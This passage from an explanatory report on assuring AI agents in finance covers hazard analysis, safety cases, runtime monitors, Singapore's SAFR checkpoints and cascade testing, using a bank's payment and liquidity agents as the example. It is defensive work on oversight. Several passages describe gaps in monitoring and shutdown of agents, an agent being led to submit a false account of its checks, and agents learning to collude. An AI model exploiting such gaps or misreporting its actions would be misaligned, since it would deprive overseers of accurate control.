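The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The release agent controls the payment queue by releasing payments, holding them and writing to customers, and it receives the vendor's fraud scores, account records and customers' replies. The payments team controls the release agent by setting its thresholds and permissions, and can switch it off. The liquidity agent controls the bank's balance at the central bank by lending money out, and it receives information about the day's payments only from the releases. The diagram already shows a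 gap, since no arrow carries the value of held payments to the liquidity agent.

The analysts then ask how each control action could produce a hazard. A controller may fail to give a required action, give an unsafe one, give an action too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The last possibility applies only to actions that take time, such as a hold, which can last for hours, and not to instantaneous ones, such as a release.

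| Type of unsafe action | Release | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not release a confirmed payment before the day's cut-off (H2) | The agent does not hold a payment although someone has just changed the payee's account number (H1) |
| Given wrongly | The agent releases a payment because of a forged invoice (H1) | The agent holds thousands of ordinary payments (H2, H3) |
| Mistimed | The agent releases a payment before the customer has answered its query (H1) | The agent orders a hold after the payment has left (H1) |
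| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply | The agent lifts a hold before its investigation is complete (H1), or keeps it after the customer has confirmed the payment (H2) |

The same exercise for the liquidity agent produces the entry "lends out cash while held payments still need it". An analyst can write that entry without foreseeing a faulty update.

In the last step, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. A controller may misjudge the state of the process, information may arrive late or not at all, or an order may have no effect. The liquidity agent's mistake resembles the lander's. It receives accurate figures for releases, infers that few payments remain, and lends the rest. The release agent misjudges for a different reason. It still treats a score of 75 as a sign of fraud after the vendor has changed what a 75 means.

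Each scenario suggests a requirement. The bank could send the total of held payments to the liquidity agent and make it reserve that amount until someone cancels the payments. It could make the release agent stop and call a person when more than, say, 5% of the day's payments are on hold. It could require the vendor to label every score with the version of the agent that produced it. The first requirement would have prevented the overnight loan, although none of the three makes the release agent more accurate.

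### What the method has found in AI agents

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA into a guideline for AI systems in general, which are harder to inspect and predict than the machines engineers first used it on. Since late 2025, several groups have focused on agents.

The most detailed of these studies concerns a coding agent inside an AI company. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a generic company from public documents. They assumed it already had monitoring, human code review and restricted permissions, and looked for ways people could still lose control of the agent's changes. In one of the unsafe actions they describe, the safety team shuts the agent down after it has done the damage. This happens in one scenario because company procedure delays the shutdown order after the team recognizes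 the danger, and in another because the warning waits in a queue. A monitor that reviews sessions only after they end may also be too late, because the company may accept the code before the risk score arrives.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. One is to check the description of an organization for missing responsibilities. In the public documents, they found someone with the authority to widen an agent's deployment, but no one named as having the authority to narrow it or to pause or restrict the agent. The other method is to look for harm that builds up while everyone works within acceptable limits. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove alarms that never catch anything, and reviewers get more code to read in the same number of hours. The same pressures cause these changes, so several safeguards weaken together. The researchers also describe a company that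 upgrades its model overnight while its monitoring remains calibrated to the old one, which is close to what happened in the payments example.

They had no operating data from any company, so they could not say how often any of this occurs. But they did discard two patterns, one as unrealistic and the other as ordinary software quality management. The patterns they kept concern the organization around the model, so tests of the model alone would not have revealed them.

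Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, turn requirements into rules that software can enforce. In their example, a calendar agent resolves clashes between appointments. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. The researchers first derive a requirement in ordinary language, that notifications must leave out private information unless the user authorizes it. They then restate it as a rule about data: no email may contain event details that are private to people other than its recipient.

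Software outside the agent enforces the rules by intercepting each tool call, so the agent cannot skip them. It always blocks some data flows, always requires certain steps, allows other flows without asking the user, and refers the rest to the user. In the payments example, a rule could require the system to report the amount to the liquidity agent after every hold.

The researchers modelled this design in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model lacked the rules, but found none when the rules were included. The agent could still move meetings and notify people under the rules. No finite set of test cases could establish this result. But it applies only to a model of the system, and it depends on private data being labelled correctly. The researchers had not yet built the software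 that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

STPA identifies hazards and safety requirements. A safety case is the structured argument that a company has addressed them well enough for a stated use and setting. It consists of claims, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. A good case also includes defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail even if the evidence is genuine.

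The obvious model for autonomous systems is UL 4600, a standard written with self-driving vehicles in mind and first published in 2020 by Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organization. The developer must argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe, address long lists of topics that engineers tend to forget, and have an independent assessor examine the argument. It must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that reveal when a claim has stopped being true on the road. The standard itself sets no driving test or maximum crash rate. This approach suits agents because regulators could not devise a test for every kind of agent in advance, but they can ask a bank to explain why its own tests are enough.

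A short case for the payment-release agent might start from the claim that the agent is safe enough to release domestic payments of up to $250,000 without a person approving each one. The argument is that the hazard analysis found three hazards and the bank controls each of them.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely releases an unauthorized payment (H1) | Repeated runs on past cases; the red team's attacks | The vendor has changed its fraud score since the tests |
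| Legitimate payments do not stay on hold past their deadline (H2) | Records of how quickly staff clear the queue | A sudden backlog exceeds what staff can review |
| Held payments do not leave the bank short of cash (H3) | A trial with half of the day's payments on hold | The feed of held amounts fails, and the liquidity agent reads the missing figure as zero |

In the backlog example, if ten people can each review 30 held payments an hour, they finish an ordinary day's 400 holds in an hour and twenty minutes, and the records look excellent. The 5,000 payments held on the morning of the update would take them nearly 17 hours, unless they stopped reviewing and released everything at once. More records from ordinary days would not help, because the claim is false when that many payments are held. The bank could limit the claim to days with at most 1,200 holds, which would take four hours to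 review, and add a control that takes over above that number. The performance indicator would be the number of payments on hold.

Researchers have started to write safety cases for AI agents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes one for a coding agent at a fictional company called RobotCorp. It covers harm caused through the company's product code separately from other harm, and states what each step of the argument depends on. Because the decision is whether to fund further work, the conclusion is only that a safety case could be made once RobotCorp has installed certain controls and gathered the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe without qualification from claims that it is safe under specific constraints. Only the second kind is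 likely to be credible for an agent, so the sketch above specifies domestic payments and a maximum amount.

### Runtime assurance

The control that takes over above 1,200 holds is an example of runtime assurance. A complex controller does the normal work while a monitor checks how close the system is to a safety limit. Before the system reaches the limit, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Computer scientists developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. F-16 fighters carry a related system, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

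This is attractive for AI because the engineers need not prove anything about the complex controller. They have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. But the switch must happen early enough. If L is the limit, r the fastest rate at which the system can approach it, and d the delay before the simple controller takes effect, the monitor must act when the system reaches

L − r × d

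Suppose the bank wants never to have more than $40 million on hold. On the morning of the update, holds grew by $100 million over eight hours, or $12.5 million an hour. With a half-hour delay, the monitor must act when holds reach $33.75 million. If holds could grow by $60 million an hour, it would have to act at $10 million, which holds might reach on a busy but normal day. A bank that prepares for faster failures therefore has to accept more false alarms or shorten the delay. This example does not show whether real shut-offs are fast enough.

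Banks also have to decide what the simple controller should do. An aircraft can climb away from the ground, but a payment system has no state that is safe for everyone. Holding every payment keeps money from thieves but creates both of the other hazards. The simple controller might release payments under $10,000 to payees the customer has paid before, queue the rest for staff, and make the liquidity agent reserve the full amount. These rules are few enough to check completely. They would still delay some customers' payments and let some fraud through, so the bank has to choose between those harms in advance.

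Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for agents built on language models. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how, over long sessions, an agent can gradually stop observing the safety limits it had at the start or get stuck in a loop that no longer has anything to do with its surroundings. The proposed remedies include interceptors modelled on Simplex, which keep the limits outside the agent's memory. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues propose a system that lets banks monitor and authorize an agent's actions as it works, because checks before deployment cannot anticipate everything it may do.

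### Singapore's SAFR, gate by gate

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a more concrete design for finance in its white paper of 3 July 2026, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). The design places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists eight companies that helped develop SAFR, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. The paper has no legal force and, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes, is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

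MAS and the companies wanted to close a gap between model risk management, which examines a system before deployment, and auditing, which examines it afterwards. Nobody checks the system at the moment it acts. Boksic (2026) quotes this reasoning in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, a post for a company that sells monitoring software. For example, if the release agent wanted to send $180,000 to a supplier with a new bank account, nobody would check the payment as the agent made it.

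At the first gate, authorization, the agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI*, the system matches the agent to its entry in a register before it evaluates anything else. An unregistered program that imitates the release agent should fail this check.

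At the second gate, the system checks the proposed payment against the institution's rules. Some rules are fixed, such as the $250,000 limit. Others concern the quality of the agent's evidence and often yield only a probability. The system then denies the action, executes it, executes it with a flag for later review, or pauses it for a person to review. The choice depends on how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The $180,000 payment is within the limit, but it is large, hard to reverse and going to a new account, so a bank would probably have a person review it.

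Escalation is the third gate. In many institutions today, it is an email alert or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record of the answer. Under SAFR, the reviewer would receive the agent's evidence in a consistent form. Approval has little value if the agent can alter the payment afterwards. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are tying each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, and keeping the approval step outside the agent.

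The last gate is a tamper-evident log that records the envelope, the agent's mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reasons for it, and the time each stage took. This gives validators back some of the information that a bank loses when no loan officer is there to override a score. For example, if reviewers keep rejecting payments that the agent would have released, the agent probably needs improvement.

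Banks can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. The agent can produce the record itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept its calls to other systems. The choice matters because, as Boksic notes from the white paper, an attacker could induce an agent to submit a false but consistent account of its checks. Boksic has a product to sell here, but the point is sound. With a separate record of the agent's actual calls, the bank can check that account.

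SAFR might well have missed the start of the trouble on the morning of the update. Each hold was within the release agent's mandate, involved one customer's money and was easy to reverse, so 5,000 of them could pass one at a time. The checkpoint would have had a better chance of catching the overnight loan, which was very large and $100 million above normal. A person asked to approve it might have wondered why so much cash was left over. But the bank would have needed to put the liquidity agent behind the checkpoint too, and to have a good idea of how much it normally lends overnight.

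### Imagination, bias and open-ended work

STPA covers only what the analysts put on their diagram. The payment example makes the method look better than it is, because anyone who has read about the morning of the update knows that the liquidity agent belongs on the diagram. A payments team that drew only its own agent, the queue and the customers could fill in every cell of the table and never find H3. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, and argue that STPA at least records the analysts' judgments so that others can challenge them.

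Better procedures can help to some extent. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives scenarios a fixed form so that reviewers can look for missing ones. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, supply prompts about how AI can go wrong as part of a control system. Analysts can also have a language model suggest scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues did this, but warn that it may skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind. The hazards include a doctored system description that steers the analysis and a report that goes out with unresolved errors. These aids make the analysis more complete within the chosen boundary, but do less to ensure that the boundary is right.

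The method also leaves out likelihood. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for systems that learn by trial and error, describes the method as worst-case analysis. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because they lacked the data to justify a ranking. A bank that finds sixty hazards but can afford only ten controls has to rank the hazards, and to do that it needs the frequencies and amounts that its validators measure.

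Safety cases have a different weakness, which Leveson herself has criticized. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the case was full of errors and that a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work.

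Defeaters are the main remedy because they make the writers of a safety case say how they could be wrong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to record and manage them. But a team can fill in defeaters mechanically, choosing only those it can answer. Someone outside the team has to raise the difficult ones and be able to block the launch. Banks may have an advantage because effective challenge already gives their validators that role. A safety case that a bank's own validators challenge would probably be better than one that engineers write for a regulator to file.

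Doshi and colleagues confine their method to agents with narrow tasks, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent that may do almost anything. The release agent's task is narrow when it releases or holds a payment, and a cap of $250,000 is easy to enforce. Its investigations are more open-ended. It decides whom to write to and what to ask, and a badly phrased question could warn a suspected criminal that the bank is watching. "Do not tip off a suspect" is a clear enough rule for a trained employee, but no simple check on amounts or data labels can enforce it. The bank could have a second model read each message before it goes out, but that model would also make mistakes, and someone would have to validate it, much as they would a credit score.

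Supporters can reply that the bank should then narrow the agent's job, for example by limiting it to a set of approved questions. Doshi and colleagues go further and accept that some high-stakes settings may call for very little autonomy, or for no agent at all. This position is consistent, but it may not suit a bank that bought an agent for its flexibility.

Systems with several agents remain largely unexplored. Barrett and colleagues limited their work to a simple control system and left multi-agent systems for later. An analyst can show in a diagram that customers who resend their payments may push the vendor's scores higher. The diagram cannot show whether the scores will rise by two points or by twenty before anyone notices, because that depends on how the customers and the agents react to one another.

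## The view that the connected system itself must be tested

How much resent payments raise the fraud scores depends on how soon customers lose patience, how strongly the vendor's agent reacts to repeats, and how fast staff clear the queue. Nobody can work out the result by studying only one of these. Supporters of the third view would therefore test the agents together, with simulated customers, as one system.

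Their argument is mostly logical. A replay of recorded payments leaves out the reactions that make up a cascade, and so does a larger or harder set of replays. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) conclude that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. In one of their invented examples, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% jump in demand for retro games consoles. A second agent orders stock to match, a third raises prices by 250%, and customers lose interest just as the stock arrives. Ordering more and charging more are both reasonable responses to the forecast, so a validator could easily pass each agent.

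Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, object that banks' model risk frameworks assume stable models and one-time validation, while financial AI systems increasingly depend on one another. The criticism of one-time validation is unfair to banks that monitor their models continuously, but monitoring each model separately still misses how they depend on one another. Supporters of this view would still test single agents. Reid and colleagues recommend such tests because one unreliable agent can start a cascade.

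The methods come largely from power grids and cloud computing, and some demand far more data than others.

### Mapping who depends on whom

A dependency map is a directed graph, with a point for each system and an arrow from A to B if B uses A's output. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes building this map into the bank's model inventory. Each agent's configuration file names its underlying model, its tools and the agents it relies on, and software would read these files to draw the arrows. If an agent failed its tests, the software would block every agent that relies on it, directly or through other agents.

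Narayanan and Nagaraj tried the rule on an invented inventory of 17 agents and 15 arrows, without running any language models. When the agent that executes trades failed, the software blocked six others and left ten running. They prove that the blocked agents are always exactly the failed agent's descendants, but this follows from how they define blocking and is not evidence that real errors travel along the arrows. The six blocked agents include the one that monitors position limits and the one that sends alerts when a trader breaches them, so a bank that followed the rule would lose both when its trading agent failed.

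For the payments example, the map has only two arrows, from the vendor's agent to the release agent and from there to the liquidity agent. Like the control structure in STPA, it would have pointed the validator to the liquidity agent. It would not have shown the customers, since they do not appear in any configuration file. The payments that customers resend also form a loop, which Narayanan and Nagaraj's graph does not allow. Narayanan and Nagaraj represent loops by copying the agents once for each round, up to a fixed number of rounds, but somebody has to know about the loop before it can be represented this way.

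Power grid records show that failures often spread between lines that are not directly connected on a map of the network. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) maps 14 years of line outages from one North American utility onto its network. In about 23% of cases, the next failure in a cascade was the same line tripping again, and in 17% it was a neighbouring line. In the remaining 60%, it was a line that did not touch the previous one, and half of all steps covered more than 100 miles. Electricity reroutes across the whole network when a line fails, and a storm can bring down lines that are far apart. A shared AI model or cloud provider could similarly cause failures in agents that are not directly connected.

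A map also has no quantities. An arrow shows that B depends on A, but not whether B could keep working without A.

### Surviving any single loss

Grid planners answer that question with a rule called N−1, which requires a network of N elements to keep working after losing any one of them. In North America the rule is part of *TPL-001-5.1*, a planning standard from NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the grid. Most of the standard has been enforceable since July 2023, according to Texas RE (2024), which monitors compliance in Texas. The table in the standard's predecessor, *Standard TPL-001-4*, lists the single losses that planners must consider, including the loss of a generator, a transmission circuit or a transformer. Generally, only customers served directly by the failed element may lose power.

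Suppose three parallel power lines, each with a rating of 100, carry 60 each. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and stay within their ratings. If the lines carry 70 each, the same failure puts 105 on each of the other two, so both trip and no power gets through. In both cases, an inspector who looked at any one line before the failure would see it working well below its rating. A system of n equal lines can survive the loss of one only if each carries at most (n−1)/n of its rating, which is about 67% for three lines and 90% for ten.

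To apply the rule, planners need a list of the elements, the load and capacity of each, and a way to work out where the load goes after a failure. They don't need to know how likely any failure is, which is especially useful to a bank with new agents and no history of failures.

A bank could apply it to the payment system by removing one part at a time. If somebody switched off the release agent, all 10,000 daily payments would go to the staff, who would need 33 hours to review them at 300 an hour. The off switch is one of the bank's main safeguards, yet using it would cause a backlog twice as large as the one on the morning of the update.

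The rule covers only one loss at a time. Three lines that carry 60 each survive the first failure, but a second puts 180 on the last line. Planners can check pairs too, though the number of cases grows quickly. Seventeen agents have 136 pairs and 680 groups of three. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), attributed the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 to an accumulation of circumstances that went far beyond N−1. The operator has an interest in this conclusion, because it implies that the grid met the usual criterion that day. But a European expert panel later also found several interacting factors, which led to fast voltage increases and a cascade of generators disconnecting, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators.

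Planners must also allow for failures of the equipment meant to contain other failures. Under the North American standard, they had until July 2025 to plan corrections for certain protection-system parts that have no backup. In 2019 FERC, the federal energy regulator, had proposed requiring such plans where a protection failure combined with a severe fault could set off a cascade.

For agents, the larger gap is that N−1 covers only parts that stop working. The vendor's agent kept working on the morning of the update, but the meaning of its scores had changed. A bank would therefore have to run each case at least twice, once with the part stopped and once with it producing wrong output.

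### The branching number

Neither the map nor the single-loss rule gives the typical size of a cascade. For that, engineers use the branching number b, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. One initial failure causes b others on average, these cause b² more, and so on. If b is below 1, the expected total is

1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b)

The total is 2 failures at b = 0.5, 10 at b = 0.9 and 50 at b = 0.98. The formula assumes that b is the same for every component and at every stage, that two failures never bring down the same component, and that the system never runs out of components. If b is above 1, the sum grows without limit, and a cascade that gets going stops only when few components remain or somebody intervenes.

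The average cascade size rises steeply as b approaches 1, which makes b hard to use with rough data. An estimate of 0.9 that could be off by 0.05 either way implies an average cascade of 7 to 20 failures. Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, 41% of cascades at b = 0.9 stop after the first failure, while a few run into the hundreds. A bank could see many harmless incidents in a row and still be at risk of a very large one.

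Dobson and colleagues estimated b from the utility's 10,942 automatic outages. They treated an outage as part of the current cascade if it came less than an hour after the previous one, and as a new stage if it came more than a minute after. On average, b was 0.28. When they gave the same outages random times, it fell to 0.08, so chance explains only a small part of the spread. Dividing the number of outages at each stage by the number at the stage before shows how b changed during a cascade:

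| Stage | Line outages | Ratio to previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 7,911 | |
| 1 | 1,347 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 497 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 272 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 170 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 114 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 90 | 0.79 |

The ratio is far from constant. If b were fixed at 0.28, fewer than one outage would have occurred at the tenth stage in 14 years, but the utility recorded 40. Each outage weakens the network for the next, and the cascades that reach the later stages are disproportionately those that began in bad conditions. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, found that 0.5% of all cascades reached ten or more stages, counting the initial one, but 3.7% of those during storms did. A single average for b therefore understates the risk of long cascades in bad conditions.

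Researchers have started to use similar models for AI agents. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) describes how claims multiply in a group of agents. In this model, cascades stay small when the branching number is below 1, grow rapidly when it is above 1, and vary widely in size when it is close to 1. The number of agents and the length of text they can handle eventually stop the growth.

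Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim spreads. In each round, an agent that relies on the claim passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β, and drops it with probability δ. While few agents rely on the claim, their number grows if

βρ > δ

Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom, which Xie and colleagues build from message logs. It is 0 for a one-way chain, 1 for a single ring, and n − 1 if n agents all read one another. When they fitted the model to four arrangements of agents, δ was never above 0.025, so the agents very rarely dropped a false claim once they had accepted it. Because ρ is 0 in a one-way chain, the criterion never predicts growth there, even though an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. The bank's three agents form such a chain, but adding the customers turns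 it into a ring.

The branching number gives a rough estimate of how many holds resent payments could add. Suppose each held payment leads to b more on average, through resending and higher scores. The 5,000 original holds then grow to a total of 5,000/(1 − b), which is 10,000 at b = 0.5 and 25,000 at b = 0.8. The bank could estimate b from ordinary days by counting how often customers resend a held payment. The grid data suggest that b would be higher on a bad day.

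### Simulating many agents at once

A simulation models the behaviour of each part separately instead of using a single average. Reid and colleagues say it must contain the environment, the agents, the channels through which they communicate, and the controls on what they may do. The environment is artificial, but the agents should have the same model, prompts and tools that they will have in use, because a small change of wording can alter how the group behaves. The testers then vary one thing at a time, for example by doubling the number of agents, delaying a message or inserting an agent that malfunctions, and run each case several times.

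A bank would use simulation to look for thresholds. In the payments example, it could raise the share of customers who resend from 10% to 80% and find the point at which the backlog grows faster than staff can clear it. Kurshan and colleagues note that banks and researchers already use simulated markets for stress testing, and warn that agents that learn in them can also learn to manipulate or collude.

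The results depend on what the testers put in. If they simulate customers who wait patiently for three days, the loop never forms. Reid and colleagues list further weaknesses, such as runs too short for agents to adapt to one another and inputs tidier than real ones. Adding detail does not necessarily improve a simulation, because each added detail must also be calibrated.

To allow for such errors, they suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. If the bank ran short of cash on 2% of simulated days and chose a factor of 5, it would plan for a shortage on 10% of days. They would set the factor by how well the testers have validated the simulation, which leaves a lot to judgment. If a failure never occurred in the simulation, its estimated rate stays at zero whatever the factor.

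Comparing a simulation with records is a better check where records exist. Dobson and colleagues did this for OPA, a simulator of grid cascades. OPA matched the utility's records for long jumps between successive outages but produced too few short ones. They suspect that OPA left out too much detail about protection equipment and parallel lines. An earlier comparison found that OPA reproduced blackout sizes well, but not how outages multiplied in the later stages of a cascade.

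### Breaking parts on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system and recording what happens. Cloud companies made it routine under the name chaos engineering. Netflix's ChaosMonkey shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones, as *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) explains. Engineers define normal behaviour and a failure scenario, then inject the fault and watch how the system responds. According to *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025), Amazon and Microsoft also use the method.

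Netflix deliberately causes failures in its live system, so it doesn't need a realistic copy. A bank could hardly do the same when the failures might disrupt customers' wage and rent payments. It has to test a copy instead, so the results depend on how closely the copy matches the live system.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026), from January, describes itself as the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate agents built on language models. Several related tools followed, including *AgentCheck* (2026), from July, which changes the replies that an agent receives from its tools. It reports that, across five set-ups, agents passed about nine tests in ten when a tool failed outright, but fewer than half when it returned bad data. One of the set-ups used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so newer agents may do better. The difference is still relevant to the payments example, where the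 release agent received a wrong score that looked normal.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaged the messages between agents instead. They ran small groups of agents on 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair, and in more than 29,000 runs they dropped, delayed, truncated or corrupted messages, or replaced them with old ones. About 80% of the runs in which a fault took effect ended in failure. Among failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing, because the receiving agent could read what was left and carried on.

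Zhou and colleagues also compared different ways of connecting the agents. When agents passed their work along a single line or through a supervisor, about 3% of runs with a fault succeeded. With a second route from the agent that gathered the evidence to the one that made the decision, 53% did. In a matched comparison, adding this route rescued 19–27% of failed runs, while switching to another AI model rescued at most 4.5%. These results strongly support testing connections, but the second route carried a copy made before the fault, so the fault never reached it. When the researchers let the same fault reach every route, the protection failed.

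A different problem arises if the software crashes after the release agent sends $180,000 to a supplier but before it records the payment. If the agent tries again after the restart, it may pay twice. If it instead assumes that unrecorded payments succeeded, it may never make a payment that the crash prevented. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected such crashes into software that carries out an agent's actions on a test database of alerts and support tickets. The action was repeated in 117 of 200 cases with simple set-ups, and never with full safeguards. One of these safeguards is idempotency, which means the receiving system recognizes a repeated request and acts on it only once.

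Xu then switched off the step in which the software checks with the receiving system after a crash. The software still duplicated no actions, but in all 100 cases it could not determine whether the action had happened. A bank in that position would not have paid the supplier twice, but it could not have told the supplier whether it had paid. The full safeguards cut the number of actions per second to about a seventh of what the simplest set-up achieved. When the system that stores the evidence failed, 75 of 100 cases remained unresolved.

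A bank could simulate the morning of the update in a sandbox containing the release agent, the liquidity agent, a stand-in for the vendor's agent that replays recorded scores, and simulated customers. The team would first write down what counts as normal, for example that the bank's account always holds enough to cover every payment still on hold. It would then raise the scores as the vendor's update did and run the simulation through the rest of the day. When the liquidity agent lends out cash needed to cover held payments, the condition fails, and the team knows which action broke it and when.

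The hazard analysis suggested a cash reserve for held payments, so the team could next add one and run the same day again. The overnight loan would shrink to its proper size, but the backlog would remain, so the bank would learn that the reserve alone is not enough.

The team also needs to trace what happened. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents software that marks each injected fault in a record of the run, so that engineers can see whether the fault spread. Real incidents have no such marks, so *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) removes them from 275 test runs and sets the task of finding the fault from the remaining records. Bank staff would have faced much the same task when they noticed the backlog.

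Fault injection tests only the faults on the testers' list. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its list on incidents from 1,774 software repositories, which is better than guessing, but those incidents concern the connections between agents and tools, and none involves a bank's cash position.

### Working back from the failure

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works back to the conditions that would produce it. Banks already use these tests for their finances, by asking what would make the business fail.

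Suppose the bank can borrow at most $40 million at short notice. It will fail to meet its obligations if the liquidity agent lends out more than $40 million that held payments still need. The average payment is $20,000, so that would take 2,000 held payments, a fifth of a normal day's total. The team then asks what could hold 2,000 payments at once. The cause could be a faulty score, a missing score feed, a mistyped threshold, a failure of the customer records that the agent uses in its investigations, or several staff off sick on a busy Friday. Most of these have nothing to do with AI, and a team that set out to test the agents might have missed them.

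The method needs a clear definition of failure and people who know the business well. It shows how little has to go wrong, but not how likely that is, and it covers only failures that someone has thought to define. A simulation can help with the search. Reid and colleagues advise testers looking for rare outcomes to disrupt the simulation deliberately, because repeating normal days is an inefficient way to find them.

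### From simulation to full use

None of these tests is realistic enough to settle the matter alone, so Reid and colleagues would run them in stages:

1. simplified simulations, to get early clues about how the agents interact;
2. a sandbox with realistic constraints and no connection to the outside world;
3. a pilot in real use, on a small scale and with extra human oversight;
4. full use, with monitoring for both known and unknown failures.

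Each stage exposes the organization to more harm than the one before and tests the conclusions from earlier stages. If customers in the pilot resend payments twice as often as in the simulation, the bank should find out why before going further. Staged release needs time, a way to limit the pilot, and someone willing to stop the release.

Reid and colleagues point out that the extra oversight in a pilot can hide the problems it is meant to reveal, because people quietly correct the agents' mistakes. A pilot's small scale can hide them too. If the release agent handles 500 payments a day in the pilot, worth about $10 million in total, a fault that holds half of them ties up $5 million, which this bank can easily borrow. At full scale, the same fault ties up $100 million. Like the three lines, the system can look sound at one load and collapse at another, so the bank would need to test it at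 full load in the sandbox even after a successful pilot.

### Whether the models are too crude to rely on

Critics can accept all this and still doubt that a bank would learn anything reliable. A formula with one parameter cannot describe a payment system, and a detailed simulation has hundreds of parameters that nobody has measured.

Grid engineers have the same difficulty. ITC Holdings (2023), an American transmission company, calls accurate simulation of a cascade "extremely difficult" in its planning criteria and uses simple warning signs instead. For example, if an initial failure trips three or more further elements in a simulation, planners treat the result as a cascade. They can then tell that the network needs attention without predicting how far the cascade would go. A bank could adopt a similar rule and investigate any single fault that causes wrong actions in two or more other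 systems.

Some of the methods are also less expensive than they seem. The bank can make each of its three agents silent, wrong or late in turn, which gives nine cases. Running each case twenty times requires 180 simulated days. Dependency maps, the single-loss rule and reverse stress tests mostly take staff time.

The objection is much stronger against the branching number. Dobson calculates that 1,000 observed cascades, including those that stop immediately, are enough to estimate the probability of a large cascade to within a factor of about 1.5. The utility had roughly 480 cascades a year, so it would need about two years of records. (Dobson gives 1.3 years, apparently because he divides by the number of outages.) A bank has no comparable record of one agent's error causing another's. It could start keeping one. But power lines stay in place for decades, while a vendor may replace an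 agent's underlying model several times in two years, and figures from the old model may not apply to the new one.

Fault injection produces data faster because the testers cause the failures themselves. A bank can learn from these data what happens after a fault, but not how often the fault will occur. For now, it can use these methods to find weak connections and compare designs, but it can be much less confident in any estimate of the chance of a large cascade. Even comparing designs requires a realistic stand-in for the vendor's agent, which the bank does not own and may not be allowed to copy.

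## The view that some failures must be made impossible in advance

A bank that cannot estimate the chance of a large cascade can still cap how much its liquidity agent lends overnight. Supporters of the fourth view would start with limits like this. They argue that nobody can foresee every way connected systems can fail, and that some harm is permanent by the time anyone notices it. To prevent the worst outcomes, they would remove the agent's ability to cause them and rely less on tests and monitoring.

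### Perrow and the high-reliability reply

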